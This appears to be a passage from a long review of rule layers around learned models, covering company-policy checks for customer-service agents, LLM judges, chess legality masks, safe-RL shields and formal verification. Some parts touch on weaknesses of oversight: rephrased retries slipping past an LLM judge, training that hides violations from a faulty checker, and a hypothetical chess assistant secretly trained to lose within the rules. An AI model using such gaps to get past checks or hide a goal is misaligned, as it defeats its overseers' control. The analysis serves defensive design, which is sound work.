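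Some of the original answer keys were also wrong. Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page, partly because some keys required actions that the written rules forbade, such as cancelling certain flights. A rule layer that correctly blocked those actions would have made the agent fail the tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement reports corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

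### Turning written rules into checks

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had language models write the checks before the agent went into use. For each tool, a model first finds the sentences in the rule document that apply to it and writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests. For the cancellation tool, one such sentence allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A model then turns the examples into software tests and revises the code for the check until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

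Neither step was fully reliable. On average, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages relevant to each tool. Code written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of a separate set of hand-written tests when people had selected the passages, and 75% when GPT-4o had.

Even so, the checks raised pass^1 from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid. They also raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%, while reminding the agent of the rules before every action raised it only to 27.3%. The test left out the other 28 airline tasks, where a faulty check would be most likely to block an allowed action.

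Yu and colleagues counted violations directly. In their system, a language model matches each sentence of the rules to a condition that people have already programmed, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and to the tools that the sentence restricts, without writing any code. They tested the resulting checks on the second version of tau-bench and measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The table gives the results without and with the rule layer. The violation rate is the share of executed database changes that broke a rule.

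| Domain and agent | Violation rate | Tasks passed | Passed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% → 7.1% | 22.8% → 46.8% | 18.4% → 46.8% |

Violation rates without the layer depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" covers several changes the agent announced together, Gemma's rate is 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The layer still reduces these to 2.6% and 5.3%, but under this reading the retail gain in the last column nearly disappears.

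In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the layer as without it (582 compared with 611), so it did not avoid violations by doing less. In the airline tasks, however, the Llama agent with the layer passed 117 of 250 conversations while making only 28 changes. It changed nothing in at least 89 of the conversations it passed. Many airline tasks correctly end with no change to the database, so blocking actions can raise the score without making the agent better at carrying out allowed requests.

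*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also found that pass^1 on the airline tasks rose by 15 percentage points with coded checks. The share of conversations with a change that was not part of the task's correct solution fell by 19 points. Most of the 33 calls blocked by the checks were cancellations the rules did not allow or compensation payments of the wrong amount.

Sankar and colleagues had people review and correct every rule, and tested five Qwen models in all three of the older domains. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the rule layer and none with it. The share of tasks passed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the layer only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The hints helped the four smaller models but not the largest, which passed 75.9% of tasks without hints and 71.2% with them. Each model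 attempted each task only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

### Training agents on company rules

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains the rules into the model's weights, because processing a long rule document in every prompt takes a lot of compute. It sorts the rules into factual, behavioural and conditional types and generates training data for each. *MUA-RL* instead uses reinforcement learning on conversations where the agent talks with users and calls tools. No published study seems to compare a trained agent with a rule layer on the same company rules, so it is unclear how close training would come to the violation rates in the table.

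A trainer who used the tau-bench score as the reward would reward some violations. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 239 conversations passed without the rule layer, but 52 of them broke a rule, mostly by making a second change after a single confirmation. All 52 would have earned the full reward, so training could make this kind of violation more common. The rule layer's code could be used to penalize violations during training, but only of the rules it contains.

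### Mistranslated rules and wrong facts

A language model can translate a sensible instruction into a useless check. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

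The system looks for such defects automatically, for example by checking whether any unblocked tool can satisfy a rule's condition. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because they could not work as written. In a separate experiment with these safeguards turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass all the automatic checks and still do the opposite of what the company wanted, as one telecom rule did. The company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model translated this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. In the successful conversations, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

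*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which a translator that sees only the finished rule writes it back into prose and the system compares that prose with the original. If a programmer had counted the invented airline's 24 hours from departure instead of booking, the prose would mention departure and reveal the mistake.

Back-translation cannot reveal a rule that nobody encoded. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved one of two rules that the system had never translated. One of these rules restricts which card or account can receive a refund.

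A workflow can also break the rules even when every step correctly passes its own check, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. If refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, an agent could refund $300 without approval by issuing three refunds of $100 for the same booking. To prevent this, the rule layer has to check the total refunded for the booking, not just the current refund.

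Even a correctly translated rule gives the wrong result if the facts are wrong. If the database stores booking times without a time zone, a booking made 23 hours ago could appear to be 28 hours old. Sankar and colleagues prove mathematically that their program applies its formal rules correctly, but the proof assumes that the program reads the true state of the database. The proof also doesn't cover whether the formal rules match the prose.

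### Allowed actions that the layer blocks

The airline in tau-bench does not let customers change basic economy flights, but it lets them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues' system blocked both, because the agent uses the same tool for both. The hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so these upgrades were counted as violations and the blocks as correct. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed a sample of the blocked tool calls with the help of another language model.

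Stricter rules can stop attacks but also block ordinary customers' legitimate requests. In a banking test, the same system allowed payments only to recipients the customer had named or paid before. It blocked every attempted transfer to an attacker's account but also refused to pay a bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

A rule layer can prevent most violations by allowing very little. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. As with the heavily penalised harvesting agents, a low violation rate is hard to interpret without the share of completed tasks.

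### Rules about words and omissions

Some company rules cover what an agent tells customers and don't involve a tool call. *PROBE* (2026) tests a flight-booking assistant on rules such as stating the fare class and refund terms with every quote. An agent that leaves out the terms has broken the rule before the customer buys anything, and its later tool call to book the flight may look correct.

A program can handle the simplest of these rules by adding the standard refund terms to every message that contains a price. It is much harder to write a program that recognises a misleading promise in the agent's own words.

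Checks on tool calls also miss actions that the agent should have taken. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect when an agent wrongly declines to cancel a flight. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks the steps that each request requires and prompts the agent to complete any missing ones.

### A second language model as judge

A second language model can act as a judge, reading the conversation and the company rules to decide whether to allow an action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a judge before every call that changes the database, partly because keyword checks fail when a customer uses different words. A judge can also assess unfair treatment and misleading promises, which ordinary code cannot.

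The judge is another language model, so it can make mistakes, and retries make a wrong approval more likely. Suppose it approves a forbidden refund 5% of the time. If its errors are independent and the agent asks five times in different words, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A coded check would give the same answer each time. A system with a judge therefore needs to limit repeated requests, perhaps by having a person review the case after the second refusal.

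Yu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge with their hand-written checks on 159 tool calls, a sample that deliberately included many suspected violations. The two disagreed on 77 calls. According to the recorded facts, the judge was wrong in 30 of these cases and the checks in 3, and one case remained unresolved. In four of its errors, the judge ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour limit, which a program can check by subtracting one time from the other.

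The other 43 disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation rule. A better judge would probably make fewer arithmetic errors, but neither it nor the code could determine what the company meant. The code applies its author's reading every time.

Yu and colleagues also built a judge similar to PolicyGuard's and compared it with their coded layer on the airline tasks. The share of tasks passed was almost the same, 47.2% with the judge and 47.6% with the code. The judge's pass^5 was higher, 38.0% compared with 32.0%, but the difference could be due to chance. Conversations took 74% longer with the judge. When the researchers replaced it with a model running on their own computers, pass^5 dropped to 16.0%.

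Based on these results, the invented airline should leave the 24-hour limit to code and use a confirmation button for rule 2. A judge could check each message for missing refund terms before the customer sees it, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. The judge could also recommend refunds for unfair treatment, but a person should approve large ones.

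## The general argument for a separate rule layer

The case for placing a separate program after a learned model does not depend on chess, refunds or JSON. In general form, it has five premises:

1. A model that samples its outputs gives forbidden ones some probability, so training makes violations rarer without excluding them.
2. A program can decide whether an output breaks the rule.
3. The program knows the true state, such as the position on the board.
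4. Every output passes through the program before it has any effect.
5. At least one acceptable output remains after the program has blocked the forbidden ones.

If all five hold, the model and the program together never break the rule, which the model alone cannot guarantee. In practice, any of them can be false.

### Testing the premises

A system that always takes the most probable output instead of sampling can be sound, meaning that it never makes an illegal move. All 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models still made illegal moves this way, but a better network might make none.

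It is hard to know that a network will never make an illegal move. Chess has far too many reachable positions to test one by one, and even millions of trials without a violation only provide evidence about situations like those tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A program that lists legal chess moves is short enough for people to read, test piece by piece and perhaps prove correct. The stronger argument for a separate rule layer is therefore that engineers can often verify that a short program follows a rule, but can rarely verify this for a large network.

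This advantage disappears if the program is unreliable. The code that Gemini wrote for the card game Hand of War was wrong on almost 2% of new steps, while the most accurate chess model in Balogh and Jelasity's experiment made illegal moves 0.02% of the time in unseen games. The games differ, but the figures show that a checker can be wrong more often than a good model.

Even so, a checker with many errors can help. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that break the rule, m the share of these violations that the checker misses, and f the share of permitted outputs that it wrongly rejects. If the model can retry without limit and the errors are independent, the share of violations among the accepted outputs is

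em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

This is lower than e whenever m + f is less than 1, so the checker only has to approve a larger share of permitted outputs than of forbidden ones.

A rule layer can also block permitted outputs. Suppose a very good model breaks the rule once in 10,000 outputs, and the checker misses 10% of violations and wrongly rejects 1% of permitted outputs. In a million outputs, the checker stops 90 of the 100 violations and blocks about 10,000 permitted outputs, or 111 for every violation it stops. That may be acceptable in a system that sets medicine doses but not in one that suggests films.

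A checker can make things worse if it has the wrong state. If a chess rule checker missed the opponent's last move, it may not register that the king is in check. It would approve moves that leave the king there, and it might reject the only move that saves it. The layer also fails if the model can bypass it. If an airline's agent can write directly to the database, checking the refund tool won't stop it from issuing refunds that way. Some rules also require judgement that no program can make, as the customer-service rules showed.

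### Rules that require looking ahead

A permitted action can lead to a situation in which every option is forbidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but it has to brake long before that.

They also describe a water tank that must hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it in that state for at least three seconds.

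Suppose the tank contains 97 litres, and a checker checks only one second ahead. It lets the controller open the valve, because the level will be at most 99 litres a second later. But the controller may then have no safe option, because it is too early to close the valve and leaving it open could raise the level to 101 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues avoid such traps with a shield, a rule layer that they compute in advance from the rules and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move and the controller responds. The standard solution starts with all the states that break no rule. It removes every state where some move by the environment would leave the controller with no action that leads back into the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out. Call the remaining set W. In state g, after observation l, the shield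 allows the actions

{a : next(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where next(g, l, a) is the state that follows. For the tank, this means that the controller may not open the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and bring the level to 99. It also may not close the valve below 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow can remove 3. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

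The researchers prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the system never breaks the rules and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

Both proofs depend on the model of the environment. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. A more cautious model would prevent this, but it would also make the shield block more harmless actions.

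Token masks need this kind of lookahead, so they use a parser that allows a token only if the text can still end legally. Company rules may need it too. For example, an airline may have to get every stranded passenger onto a flight by midnight. Cancelling a passenger's seat at noon breaks no rule, but the airline may then be unable to comply if the later flights are full. Chess layers don't need it, because the game ends when a player has no legal move.

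### Blocking before or after the choice

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions as a mask does, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. In one version, the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If the ranking contains no safe action, the shield picks one itself, so it can't run out of tries as a reject-and-retry layer can.

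An engineer can place a shield after a trained agent without access to its weights. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the rules into training, which require engineers to retrain the agent whenever the rules or the environment change.

If the shield is active during training, the trainer has to decide how to score a choice that the shield replaced. Punishing the choice can teach the agent to avoid an unsafe action it has never carried out. If the trainer instead gives the blocked choice the reward that its replacement earned, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, because it is not penalized for them. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, since even punishment cannot guarantee that the agent has stopped choosing unsafe actions. The harvesting agents had a similar problem when their mask was removed.

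In one experiment, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a 9×9 grid in a set order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. With large penalties and no shield to block unsafe actions, the robot never reached the maximum reward. It did reach the maximum with a shield and penalties for blocked actions. It also did so with ordinary penalties and no shield, but broke the safety rules along the way. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. The robots penalised for blocked actions ended up with worse routes, so a penalty can do harm even when a shield prevents every violation.

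In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations but did not change the score. The researchers had a precise model of the grids and read the shield's inputs for Seaquest directly from the simulator, so these tests provide little evidence about cases where the program has to estimate the state.

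### Language models as proposers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to planning. They argue that a language model can suggest plans but cannot guarantee that they work or reliably check them. In their design, which Tang later adapted for chess puzzles, the model proposes a plan and outside critics examine it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each step is possible and the plan stays within budget. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. The critics' comments go into the model's next prompt, and the system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

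The hard critics make the system sound, meaning that every plan it returns is correct according to their checks. Its completeness, or ability to find a solution when one exists, depends on the model. In the team's tests on Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, GPT-4 solved about 35% of problems in one attempt. With a plan checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, this rose to 82%. In a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10% and returned no plan for the rest.

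Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring problems. Checking made the results worse, because the model failed to recognise correct answers and moved on to wrong ones, so they don't accept a language model as a hard critic.

Their claim that language models cannot plan is stronger than the argument for a rule layer requires. They argue partly that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. But a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers can spend more time on harder problems. They respond that such methods change the original task, but that change matters little to an engineer who only needs a plan. *LLM Chess* also found that reasoning models make far fewer basic errors. A rule layer can still be worthwhile for a model that plans well, because it may still break a rule.

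The more practical objection is that ordinary planning programs already exist. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that these programs can be orders of magnitude more efficient on the problems they handle. But they argue that a language model can propose plans for a much wider range of problems, including those where each critic can only confirm that it has no objection. They compare this with planning for NASA missions, where several specialists must each approve a plan from their own point of view.

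### Marcus's argument from illegal moves

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites illegal chess moves as evidence that language models generally lack robust world models. He defines a world model as a lasting, updatable internal representation of things and their properties. Traditional chess programs have one because they store the position of every piece and update it after every move. In his view, language models rely on statistics in the opening and go wrong in the middle of the game, where there are too many positions to memorise. In his example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight but then tried to make that move in a game.

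Illegal moves show that a model's picture of the board or its use of the rules is unreliable, but not that it has no picture at all. Marcus knew of no solid evidence for a full internal model in any game beyond Othello, although Karvonen had reported such evidence for chess. Legal moves don't settle the question either. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports a finding that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model has an accurate picture of the world.

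*ChessBench* also attributes the models' weak play to the same failure. If that were the whole explanation, giving models a list of legal moves should improve their play. In *ChessArena*'s test positions, the list helped weak models but not the strongest ones. The test is incomplete because a list of moves is not a full model of the board, but the results don't support the idea that strong models lack only knowledge of the legal moves.

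Marcus's preferred design also does more than block illegal moves. He points to Stockfish, which uses a neural network to evaluate positions and ordinary code to generate moves and search through them. The code keeps an exact board for every continuation it considers. A language model with a mask chooses a move without that board, and the mask applies the rules only at the end. Stockfish's strength is therefore good evidence for combining learning with explicit rules, but weaker evidence for adding a mask to a language model.

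### Formal guarantees outside games

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much larger version of the same idea for AI systems that could cause serious harm. Their proposal has a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. In chess, these correspond to the rules for updating the board, the definition of a legal move, and the program that checks each move.

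They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Instructions in ordinary language that an AI system interprets rank near the bottom, and a language model that judges refunds would fall there. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a 24-hour limit, rank one level higher. The top level is a specification of everything people might want in every context, which nobody knows how to write. They acknowledge that even "harmful advice" is hard to define, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

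In a footnote, they calculate how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

At ε = 0.001, this gives 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so a proof about a long task requires a very accurate model.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool could not rule out a broken transistor or a bad landing site. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

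The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says proving a sequence safe for humans would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One reader of Dickson's post replied that some proposals are narrower, such as one for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The two sides are partly discussing different rules. A program can compare a sequence with a list of known pathogens, but it can't yet work out everything an unknown sequence might do in a human body.

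Another reply, from Agustín Martinez Suñe, is that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make an accurate model easier to build, and a guarantee based on an inaccurate one could give people false confidence.

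### Sutton's lesson and MuZero

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay often cited against built-in rules, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". Chess and Go are among his examples. He concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering the world's complexity and let the system make the discoveries.

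For rule layers, this suggests that engineers who write checkers by hand are repeating an old mistake and that larger models will make the checkers unnecessary. The chess results support part of this, since more data and better training greatly reduced illegal moves.

But the rules of chess differ in kind from the advice Sutton has in mind. "Control the centre" is a human theory about how to win, and a program may find a better one. The rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes the game chess, so learning cannot improve on it. Sutton's warning applies more to a company that tries to capture "fair treatment" in a few hand-written conditions, because those conditions only approximate what the company wants.

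The two approaches can also be combined. AutoHarness used computing power to search for a program that contains the rules, so the method was general even though the result was an explicit checker. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the rules of a new domain and human experts correct them once.

MuZero, a DeepMind system, tests more directly how much information a program needs in advance. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but its search used a perfect simulator of each game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a neural network. The network turns the current position into a set of internal numbers, predicts how those numbers change after a possible move, and estimates which moves are promising and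 who will win. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

The paper describes this as success "without any knowledge of the game rules", but an appendix shows that MuZero still received the legal moves for the position on the real board. AlphaZero masked illegal moves at every position in its search, while MuZero masked them only at the root, the position where the search starts. MuZero could therefore consider illegal moves deeper in the search, but Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred in its training games.

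This division makes sense because an illegal move deep in the search wastes some computation or slightly distorts an estimate, while an illegal move at the root would be played in the real game. MuZero's results show that a system can learn the rules well enough to plan at a superhuman level, but not that it could do without a rule layer, because the mask was on in every game it played.

MuZero's training also corrects the raw network, which ordinary training with a mask does not. Its target is the share of the search that went to each move, and illegal moves at the root get a share of zero. In the example with the bishop on f1, suppose the search gives 0.9 to b5 and 0.1 to a6. Training pushes each score by the target minus the current probability:

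| Move | Search target | Network | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| a6, loses the bishop | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| g2, illegal | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| g1, illegal | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The same update makes the blunder and both illegal moves less likely.

### Hidden ignorance and training on the verdicts

A rule layer can hide how poorly a model has learned the game. With a mask, a model that would otherwise make illegal moves on half of all boards has the same record as one that would never make any. The mask hides a useful warning, because a model that tracks a knight's position incorrectly is also likely to choose badly among the legal moves.

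An engineer can keep this information by recording what the layer blocks. With reject and retry, the share of first tries that fail is the model's illegal-move rate. With a mask, the program can add up the probability it removes at each move. A sudden rise in either number would suggest that the model has reached unfamiliar positions, and the system could then hand over to a person or a stronger program.

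The recorded verdicts can also serve as training data. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on plans that have passed the critics. They cite two successful systems, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, that trained their language models on synthetic examples checked by outside programs. However, accepted outputs only cover problems the model can already sometimes solve. Where RedPajama never found a legal chess move, it would have no accepted answer to learn from, and the checker would have to supply one.

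Training a model on the verdicts of a faulty checker can also make that checker much less useful. Suppose 20% of the model's outputs are illegal and the checker catches nine in ten of them, so it catches 18% of all outputs and misses 2%. If training makes the kinds of error that the checker catches 100 times rarer and leaves the others alone, the caught share falls to 0.18% while the missed share stays at about 2%. The checker now catches only about 8% of the illegal outputs. The model looks almost perfect in the checker's records, but about as many violations get through as before. To notice this, the engineer needs to test the trained model with a different checker or human reviewers.

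If the checker is correct, there is little reason to choose between training and a rule layer. Training makes violations rare and the layer blocks the rest, as in OpenAI's system for JSON. There is much weaker evidence that training on legality improves the performance of a system that already masks illegal actions. Frisoni and colleagues' chess models barely gained from it, and Alshiekh and colleagues' robot did worse with penalties on the larger grid. Training that also rewards good choices, as MuZero's does, has had better results.

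### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only what the rule covers, which doesn't include the quality of the permitted outputs or the system's goal. A chess assistant secretly trained to lose to one particular opponent could do so without making an illegal move, and the layer would allow every move. A shield with minimal interference permits this by design, since it lets the agent follow any policy that stays within the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the wider problem as a gap between what people specify and what they intend, and warn that a system may fail to adopt the intended goal even when the specification is right.

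An engineer could narrow the gap by adding rules about quality. A chess layer could reject any move that Stockfish rates more than one pawn worse than the best one, which would stop the assistant from giving up its queen for nothing. The assistant could still lose through a series of small mistakes, so the limit would have to be tighter. But as the limit approaches zero, Stockfish chooses nearly every move and the language model contributes almost nothing. For tasks with no equivalent of Stockfish, such as deciding whether a customer deserves an exception, the engineer can't write such a rule, so the quality of the decision depends on the model's training and on the people who review its work.
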